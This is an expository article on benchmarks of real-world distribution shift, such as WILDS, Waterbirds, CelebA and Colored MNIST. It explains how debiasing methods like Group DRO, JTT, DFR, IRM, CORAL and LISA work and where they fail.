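# Benchmarks of real-world distribution shift across time, institutions and text, and how debiasing methods perform on them

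## Distribution shift and the limits of spurious-correlation datasets

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it has to handle later. For example, a classifier that detects tumour in small image patches of lymph-node tissue might be trained on patches from three hospitals and then used at a fourth. The fourth hospital may stain its slides differently, photograph them with other equipment and see a different mix of patients. The classifier can therefore do very well on new patches from the first three hospitals and a good deal worse on patches from the fourth, although the task is the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, includes this situation as one of its ten datasets. The patches in this dataset come from five hospitals, and earlier work on similar data suggests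 that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals.

A domain is a labelled source of data, such as a hospital here or a year, user or region in other benchmarks. In-distribution (ID) performance is what a model achieves without the shift, for instance on held-out patches from the three training hospitals. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is what it achieves under the shift. The shift gap is ID performance minus OOD performance.

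The usual point of comparison on these benchmarks is standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction by a model with parameters $\theta$. Every example carries the same weight, whichever hospital it comes from. A kind of patient that makes up 1% of the training data contributes 1% of the terms, so a model can get such patients wrong with very little effect on its average penalty.

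Detecting that kind of neglect requires splitting the test set into groups. An attribute is a property of an example other than its label, such as the hospital an image comes from or the identity a comment mentions. A group is a set of examples that share an attribute, or both an attribute and a label. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

### Shift as a change of weights

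Koh and colleagues describe both training and test data as mixtures of domains. If $P_d$ is the distribution of data from domain $d$, then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

where the weights $q_d$ are never negative and add up to one. The distributions $P_d$ stay fixed, so all of the shift sits in the weights. In the tumour example the three training hospitals might have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the fourth hospital has a training weight of zero and a test weight of one.

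In domain generalization, the test domains have zero training weight because they do not occur in the training data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain has a positive training weight, but the proportions change between training and test. For example, comments that mention a particular minority may be present but rare in the training data for a toxic comment filter. The WILDS team warns in its summary for the Stanford AI Lab that a standard model may flag harmless comments of this kind as toxic.

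The formula also explains why the two settings need different measurements. A fixed model's accuracy on any mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies on the separate domains. Suppose it scores 95% on one and 60% on another. Its overall accuracy is about 93% with weights of 95 to 5 and 77.5% with equal weights, and it can't fall below 60% with any weights. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under every subpopulation shift over those groups. Domain generalization has no such bound, because the training data contain no sample from the new domain. One can only hope that the new hospital resembles the old ones in the respects that matter, and domain generalization benchmarks typically report average performance on the unseen domains.

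In practice, domain generalization and subpopulation shift can be hard to separate, because a test domain may appear in training but only very rarely. Papers also use the terms differently. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) train a model to recognize dogs from some breeds, test it on others, and call this subpopulation shift. Under the definitions above it is domain generalization, since the test breeds have a training weight of zero.

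Shifts can also be classified by what changes in the data. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, such as a new staining colour. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the label frequencies. It occurs between automatic wildlife cameras because some species are common in front of one camera and rare in front of the next. The tumour dataset avoids label shift by including equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so that the same input now goes with a different label. A single change of weights can cause all three shifts at once.

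Covariate shift and concept shift are hard to distinguish when training and test inputs don't overlap. Showing that $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed requires comparing the labels of the same input in training and at test. If the fourth hospital's slides have colours that never occur in the training slides, there is no shared input to compare. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift is then arbitrary. Their replacement pairs training inputs with nearby test inputs and compares labels within the pairs. It finds the pairs by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement. This makes concept shift estimable, but the pairing depends on the chosen measure of distance between images.

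### Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

Much of the research on these failures uses datasets with one strong spurious correlation, a link between an attribute and the label that holds in training but not at test time. A debiasing method is a training method meant to stop a model from relying on such an attribute or neglecting a group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is the background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each kind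 of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. If the four groups are treated as the domains in the mixture formula, this is pure subpopulation shift, because only the groups' weights differ between training and test.

ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. The average weights the groups by their training proportions because the test set itself is balanced. Under this weighting, a model that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy, so a high average can hide poor performance on a small group.

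The same researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without pasting images together. They chose two correlated annotations from the existing set, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. ERM scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

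*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, an even more artificial dataset built from images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each image is coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time at test. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training but is usually wrong at test. ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test, roughly as expected of a model that relies mostly on colour. The same network trained on greyscale images, which remove the colour cue, scored 73.0% at test.

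Colored MNIST can be classed as either domain generalization or subpopulation shift, depending on how its domains are defined. If the domains are the environments, the test environment is new and the task is domain generalization. If the domains are the four combinations of colour and label, the task is subpopulation shift, because all four occur in training and only their proportions change.

These datasets suit controlled experiments because the researcher knows the attribute of every image and, at least in the artificial datasets, can set the strength of the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set only because they generated the images themselves; researchers can't add blond men to CelebA this way. Sagawa's team also balanced the Waterbirds validation set, and they caution that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably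 be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which practitioners normally have.

### The case for natural shifts

Each of these datasets has one spurious attribute that matters, and the experimenter knows what it is. A hospital that adopts a tumour classifier doesn't know which attributes will matter, and staining, equipment and patients may all differ at once. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tests large vision-language models on a wider range of spurious correlations, similarly criticises the older benchmarks for covering few correlations, posing a narrow task and assuming that group labels are available.

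The correlations are also unusually easy to isolate. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds favour methods that use group information, because their spurious signals are low-dimensional (a colour, a type of background) and shift strongly. Subtle, high-dimensional shifts can weaken the conditions these methods depend on. The argument is an interpretation of earlier benchmark results and doesn't by itself show that the methods fail on other datasets.

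For measurements, the standard reference is Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to produce it, say by adding noise or fog, and natural if the images are unmodified. Since more accurate models tend to do better everywhere, they looked at what they call effective robustness:

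$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. A model with positive $\rho$ holds up better than its standard accuracy would predict.

Robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted effective robustness to the natural shift in ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image, computed to cause errors). Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but even in the best case it cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Koh and colleagues describe a method that improved robustness on a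 standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

None of this is direct evidence about Waterbirds. Taori and colleagues studied noise, blur and adversarial attacks, and their collection included no models trained with group-based debiasing methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods across several datasets and found that results on Waterbirds and CelebA correlate only mildly. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of photographs of objects in varied contexts, correlate negatively, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. A ceiling effect does not explain this, since the methods' scores are spread about equally widely on both datasets.

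This is partly because the datasets pose different problems. Bell and colleagues propose a statistic, $K$, to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups. $K$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the reweighted model assigns to the correct labels of the worst test group to the probability the ERM model assigns to them. It is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting lowered this probability. So a method that removes spurious correlations has little to remove in NICO++.

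The $K$ values also support using Waterbirds in some cases. CheXpert, a set of real chest X-rays, has a $K$ of 1.35, almost the same as Waterbirds, and CivilComments, a set of real online comments, has a $K$ of 1.00. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark with the most similar $K$. However, computing $K$ requires reliable attribute labels, which a new hospital may not have.

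Artificial shifts are also useful, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They want natural datasets to complement the older artificial ones, which allow clean analysis of a single cause. Bell and colleagues could test $K$ only because Waterbirds let them strengthen the correlation, or obscure the background with noise, and check that $K$ rose and fell as expected. Santurkar and colleagues defend their breed-style splits on similar grounds. Both halves come from one dataset, so the exact shift is known and differences in how people collected the images have little effect.

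Training on synthetic data sometimes does improve performance on real shifts. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on images with real blur. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier on an equal mix of synthetic shifted images and ordinary ones raised its accuracy on a shifted real-world dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet. Transfer seems most plausible when the artificial change closely imitates the real one, which requires knowing what the real one is. A drop in accuracy at the fourth hospital isn't enough to identify it. Staining is the main suspected cause, but the hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, and comparing their accuracies cannot separate these causes.

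## How debiasing and robustness methods work

ERM gives every training example the same weight, so a small group has little influence on the model. The simplest debiasing methods change only these weights. More complex methods first guess which examples belong to a neglected group, or retrain only part of the model, or penalize features that behave differently across domains. All of these methods depend on information or assumptions that ERM doesn't need, and they can fail when the information is missing or the assumptions are wrong.

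Consider a toxic comment filter with 1,000 training comments. The majority group has 900 of them, and a minority group, say harmless comments that mention a particular religion, has 100. Partway through training, the average loss is 0.2 on the majority and 1.0 on the minority. ERM uses only the overall average:

$$\frac{900 \times 0.2 + 100 \times 1.0}{1000} = 0.28$$

Now suppose a change to the model lowers the majority's loss to 0.15 and raises the minority's to 1.4. The average falls to 0.275, so under ERM this counts as an improvement.

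### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its group:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. If someone knows how common each group will be at test time, the right weight is the ratio of test frequency to training frequency. Writing $L_g$ for the model's average loss on group $g$, the training frequencies then cancel:

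$$\sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} \, \frac{q_g^{\text{test}}}{q_g^{\text{train}}} \, L_g = \sum_g q_g^{\text{test}} L_g$$

The test frequencies are usually unknown, so the common fallback is to weight each group by the inverse of its training frequency, which makes all groups count equally. In the comment example, the objective becomes $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.6$. The change that lowered the ERM objective would raise this one to 0.775, which is worse.

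Resampling achieves a similar effect by changing which examples the model trains on. Sagawa and colleagues implement their reweighting baseline this way, drawing from each group with equal probability. Subsampling is a cruder method that balances the groups exactly by discarding 800 of the 900 majority comments, which leaves only 200 of the original 1,000 comments for training.

Both approaches require a group label for every training example. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes two simpler variants from earlier work that need only class labels. SUBY discards examples from the large classes, while RWY samples the classes with equal probability, and both then train with ordinary ERM. Balancing the classes helps if the neglected group belongs to a rare class, as waterbirds on land do in Waterbirds. It does not help the harmless minority comments if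 harmless comments are the common class, and may reduce their weight.

Reweighting suits subpopulation shift, but it can still work poorly there because equal weights don't produce equal losses if one group is harder to learn than another. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction, Sagawa's team found that upweighting did slightly worse than ERM on the worst group. Upweighting seems to have emphasized the rare group too much, at the expense of the others.

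Reweighting can also have little effect on large neural networks, because they can often fit every training example almost perfectly. A loss of zero stays zero whatever weight multiplies it, so reweighting and ERM then have the same optimum. Reweighting therefore has to be combined with something that prevents a perfect fit to the training set, such as a strong penalty on large parameters or stopping training early.

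### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces fixed weights with weights that follow the losses. Its objective is the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

In the comment example this is 1.0, the minority's loss, which is also the highest loss the model could have on any mixture of the two groups. Sagawa and colleagues use this to rewrite the problem with a set of group weights $q_g$ that add up to one:

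$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Training alternates between the two sides of this expression. First, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its loss and rescales the weights so that they again add up to one:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. Then the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on the model's parameters, using the new weights. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, one update in the comment example gives

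$$q_{\text{majority}} = \frac{0.5\,e^{0.2}}{0.5\,e^{0.2} + 0.5\,e^{1.0}} = \frac{0.611}{0.611 + 1.359} \approx 0.31, \qquad q_{\text{minority}} \approx 0.69$$

A minority comment now counts about 20 times as much as a majority comment. The ratio is 9 under inverse-frequency weights and 1 under ERM.

The weights can also move back. Suppose that after some training the minority's loss has fallen to 0.1 and the majority's has risen to 0.4. The next update changes the weights to about 0.38 and 0.62, and later updates continue in that direction as long as the majority has the higher loss. An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa's team found it unstable in some settings. Gradual updates avoid this instability and add less than 5% to the running time.

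If the loss is convex, and so has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck, there are suitable fixed weights that could be used from the start. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and without convexity such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with two data points in which the lowest achievable maximum loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a maximum loss of 1.0.

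Group DRO, like reweighting, has a problem when a network fits its training data perfectly. If the loss is zero on every training example, it is also zero for the worst group, so there are no differences in loss between groups to adjust the weights by. With default settings on CelebA, Group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group. It did much better only with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or when training was stopped early. This is why the original paper devotes so much attention to regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

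Even with regularization, models overfit small groups more than large ones. In one regularized Waterbirds model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 1$, the term would add 0.03 to the majority comments' loss and 0.1 to the minority's. If $C$ is too large, the term overcorrects and the model does worse on the large groups.

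The method protects only the groups that someone has defined. If the filter also fails on comments in a certain dialect, and no group marks that dialect, a group's average can hide the failure, just as the overall average hid the failure on the minority. Sagawa's supplementary experiments suggest that the method can still work when the groups are somewhat inaccurate, but they don't suggest that it protects against failures tied to an attribute unrelated to any of the groups.

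### Finding the minority by its errors

Labelling every training comment with the identities it mentions is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by treating a first model's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Their method (JTT) trains a standard ERM model for a limited number of passes over the data and collects the training examples it misclassifies into an error set $E$. It then trains a second model from scratch, with extra weight on that set:

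$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the first comment filter misclassifies 60 of the 100 minority comments and 20 of the 900 majority comments. Minority comments make up 10% of the training data but 75% of the error set, so setting $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 10$ raises their share of the total weight to about 37%, without any group labels on the training comments.

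The real error sets are less pure than this. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set, which is still about 16 times their share of the training data. The set also contained many waterbirds on water, where the background helps, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Removing them from the set cut worst-group accuracy by 6 points, so part of JTT's benefit there comes from correcting class imbalance. Replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT seems to work by finding roughly the right mix of groups, with the particular examples mattering little.

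How long the first model trains matters more. If it trains for too long, it also fits the minority examples and the error set shrinks towards nothing, while stopping too early makes its errors less informative. JTT also keeps the error set fixed while the second model trains. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 or 20 passes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 10 points or more. They think a changing set is a likely reason why a related method, CVaR DRO, improves so little on ERM. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the hardest fraction of examples at each moment, and those examples keep changing.

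Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trains its two models side by side. The first is deliberately biased. In place of the usual loss it uses generalized cross-entropy,

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example that the model already gets right with 90% probability keeps 93% of its usual influence, and one at 10% keeps only 20%. The model therefore reinforces whatever it learned first and largely ignores the exceptions.

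The second model uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

$$W = \frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}} + \ell_{\text{debiased}}}$$

If a harmless comment about religion has a loss of 2.0 under the biased model and 0.5 under the other model, its weight is 0.8. A typical majority comment with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 gets a weight of 0.1.

Both methods assume that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the task itself, so the first model misclassifies the examples that break the correlation. Nam and colleagues tested this assumption on coloured digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit. A network trained to recognize the digit scored 50.3% on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they trained the network to recognize the colour instead, the same correlation barely reduced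 its accuracy. In that case there is no bias to correct, and the first model's errors don't help identify the examples that break the correlation.

An error is also a poor sign of group membership if it has another cause. If an annotator mistakenly marks a toxic comment as harmless, the comment will tend to have a high loss, and JTT and LfF will upweight it as though it came from a neglected group. On MultiNLI, the worst group was only about twice as common in JTT's error set as in the training data, so most of the upweighted examples came from other groups.

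### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far change how a model is trained from the beginning. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that most of a biased model may be fine as it is. A neural network classifier turns an input into a list of features, and its last layer predicts from a weighted sum of these features. A Waterbirds model may have good features for both birds and backgrounds but put too much weight on the backgrounds.

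Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised the worst-group accuracy of a model trained on the standard Waterbirds data from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a model that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background improved from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have started with good bird features. However, similar tests also recovered the relevant features from networks without pretraining in most cases.

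Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this observation into a procedure:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the features fixed.
3. Take a small dataset with group labels, normally the validation set, and balance it by keeping the whole smallest group and an equal number of examples from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer on the balanced data, which amounts to logistic regression.

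In the published version, steps 3 and 4 run ten times with different random subsets, and the final layer is the average of the results. A penalty drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its strength is the only setting to tune. The small dataset should come from outside the training data, since retraining the last layer on data the network has already seen works noticeably worse.

DFR wastes much less data than subsampling. Subsampling would train the entire comment filter on 200 comments, while DFR learns the features from all 1,000 and needs a balanced set only for the last layer, which has far fewer parameters.

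Retraining only the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned or has already discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object below, and let the digit predict the label perfectly in training. When the object was a piece of clothing, a new last layer could still use it. When it was a car or truck, which is much harder to recognize than a digit, the new layer could not recover it well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network may also detect a key attribute in its early layers and lose it before the last one. They retrain on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

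### A hospital that is absent from training

All of these methods change the influence of examples that are already in the data. For the tumour classifier with three training hospitals, reweighting by hospital and Group DRO both minimize some version of

$$w_1 L_1(\theta) + w_2 L_2(\theta) + w_3 L_3(\theta)$$

The loss at the fourth hospital, $L_4$, doesn't appear in the training objective. Suppose two models have identical losses at the first three hospitals, but their losses at the fourth are 0.1 and 2.0. Their weighted training losses are the same for any choice of weights. Group DRO limits the loss on every mixture of the three training hospitals, but the fourth hospital is not such a mixture. Group DRO may still help if the new hospital resembles the hardest of the old ones. DFR could adapt the last layer to the new hospital, but this would require labelled slides from it, and the hospital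 would then no longer be absent from training.

Arjovsky and colleagues make this argument precise. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, minimizing the worst loss over the training domains leads to a solution that some weighted average of their losses would also allow. They then give an example where every such average leads to the wrong model. An outcome $Y$ has a cause $X_1$ and a consequence $X_2$:

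$$X_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}(1)$$

The brackets give the variance of each noise term, and $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. Since $X_2$ is a nearly exact copy of $Y$, the best linear model gives it a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. Any weighted mixture of the domains gives a coefficient between these two. In a new domain where something else fixes $X_2$ at a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. A model that uses only $X_1$ is less accurate in training, but its best coefficient is 1 in every domain.

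Kirichenko and colleagues cite a similar example from medicine, a study of neural networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans. That cue is useless or misleading at a hospital with different tokens.

### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Formally, it seeks a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it such that $w$ is the best possible classifier for that representation in each domain separately:

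$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in training domain $e$. In the example above, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the condition, but one that keeps $X_2$ fails it because the best coefficients differ between the two domains.

Solving this directly is hard, since checking each constraint means training another classifier. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

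$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower a domain's loss. If it would, the current classifier isn't optimal for that domain. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this gradient penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

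In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. If a model uses only colour, ERM on the pooled data gives it a confidence of 85%. This is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the gradient is nonzero in both. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so the same confidence suits both and its penalty is zero. However, the colour model's squared gradients add up to only about 0.015, and its ordinary loss is clearly lower. $\lambda$ has to reach about 20 before the shape model has the lower total loss.

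IRM was designed for domain generalization, but it makes strong demands on the training domains:

- **There must be a stable relation to find.** If hospitals disagree about what counts as a tumour, no representation has the same best classifier everywhere.
- **The unstable relations must vary within the training data.** If colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in both environments, the penalty would be zero for the colour model too. Splitting one hospital's data at random into two "domains" fails for the same reason.
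- **There may have to be many domains.** The main theorem covers only linear models, and the number of domains it requires grows with the number of input features. For ten features and a representation of rank 5 (one that keeps five independent combinations of them), it is about seven.

Arjovsky and colleagues found that two domains were often enough in practice, but they had no proof of this for nonlinear models such as neural networks. The penalty also makes training sensitive to how the model is initialized. Even if the method finds a stable relation, the guarantee depends on that relation also holding at the new hospital, which data from the old hospitals can't confirm.

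### Matching features across domains

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, asks for a different kind of invariance. It tries to make the features themselves look alike in different domains, whatever their relation to the label. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, developed the neural network version for domain adaptation, where training includes labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain. Their penalty compares the covariance matrices of the features, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

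$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4k^2} \left\| C_S - C_T \right\|_F^2$$

$C_S$ and $C_T$ are the source and target covariances, $k$ is the number of features, and the norm sums the squared differences between corresponding entries. The full objective is the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. Without the classification loss, a network could bring the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point.

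Domain generalization provides no target data, so the version for that setting compares the training domains with one another. It also matches the average of each feature. Leaving out scaling factors, the penalty for a pair of domains $d$ and $d'$ with feature means $\mu_d$ and $\mu_{d'}$ is

$$\left\| \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \right\|^2 + \left\| C_d - C_{d'} \right\|_F^2$$

For the tumour classifier, this would discourage features that respond to the stain, since their averages would differ between a hospital with a pink stain and one with a purple stain.

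The same penalty can also remove useful features. Suppose half of the patches from one hospital contain tumour, but only 10% of those from another do. A perfect tumour feature, equal to 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in the first hospital, and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09 in the second. CORAL penalizes this feature even though the classifier needs it. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection with their cause-and-consequence example, where the distribution of the true cause $X_1$ changes between domains. CORAL is therefore safer when label frequencies are similar across domains.

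*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that covariances don't capture the full shape of a distribution, so two domains can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways.

### Interpolating selected examples

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, leave the features unconstrained and change the training examples instead. Their method, LISA, builds on mixup, which blends two examples and their labels in the same proportion:

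$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

The proportion $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty strength in IRM and CORAL. For text, the method blends a language model's internal representations, because averaging words would be meaningless.

Ordinary mixup picks pairs at random and can leave a spurious correlation intact. LISA picks them in one of two ways. Intra-label mixing combines examples with the same label from different domains, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The mixed image has a blended background but its label is still waterbird, so the background becomes less informative about the label. Intra-domain mixing combines examples with different labels from the same domain, such as a waterbird and a landbird, both on land. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the label becomes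 70% waterbird and 30% landbird. Both backgrounds are land, so the model can predict these proportions only from the birds.

A setting controls how often training uses each kind of mixing. Yao and colleagues found that an even split suited Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, where two attribute values correlate strongly with the label. They used only intra-label mixing on CivilComments, which has eight identities, and on the datasets whose test domains are absent from training. On three of the latter, including the tumour data, they got the best results by ignoring domains and mixing any two examples with the same label. They think this is because the domains in these datasets correlate only weakly with the labels, which leaves little spurious correlation to cancel. If so, any improvement on these datasets must come mostly from something other than cancelling spurious correlations.

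LISA also has difficulty generalizing beyond the training domains. Blending slides from two hospitals produces images somewhere between the two, so slides from a fourth hospital with a darker stain than all the others may fall outside the range of the blends. Yao and colleagues prove that their method reduces worst-group error in a linear setting, but they too assume that a new domain shares some properties with the old ones.

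### The labels each method needs

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% when Liu and colleagues tuned it for worst-group validation accuracy, but 62.5% when they tuned it for average validation accuracy. The same change lowered LfF's worst-group test accuracy from 78.0% to 44.1%. A small labelled set may be enough, since JTT did equally well with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 images), though not with a twentieth.

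That result may be optimistic for real applications, because the Waterbirds validation set has the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared Group DRO and DFR with several newer methods that use explanations of a model's predictions to correct it. They used little data and left the spurious correlation in the validation set. With so few minority examples, tuning and model selection became unreliable. They also tried to replace manual group labels with automatic ones by clustering heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. The newer methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to Group DRO, because Delzer and Bender applied it to an already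 biased model and not from the start of training.

The table lists the labels each method needs besides class labels. Group labels in the validation set allow tuning for performance on the worst group.

| Method | Extra labels in training | Extra labels in validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None |
| Reweighting by group | Group of every example | Group labels |
| Resampling by group | Group of every example | Group labels |
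| Class balancing (SUBY, RWY) | None | Group labels |
| Group DRO | Group of every example | Group labels |
| JTT | None | Group labels |
| LfF | None | Group labels, in the comparison by Liu and colleagues |
| DFR | None for the features | Group labels, both to train the last layer and to tune it |
| IRM | Domain of every example | Domain labels; Arjovsky and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on one domain in their synthetic test |
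| CORAL | Domain of every example | None in the original; Sun and Saenko set $\lambda$ so that the two losses ended up about equal |
| LISA | Domain of every example, unless it mixes by label alone | Group labels if the goal is worst-group accuracy |

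## WILDS and its ten datasets

Specialists in ecology, medicine, agriculture and other fields had already collected the data in WILDS, and many had to deal with distribution shifts in their own work. Sagawa (2020) announced the first version, with seven datasets, in December 2020 in *WILDS v1.0 Release*. Version 1.1 added results on code completion and an analysis of police stops in New York, and by July 2021 WILDS had grown to ten datasets.

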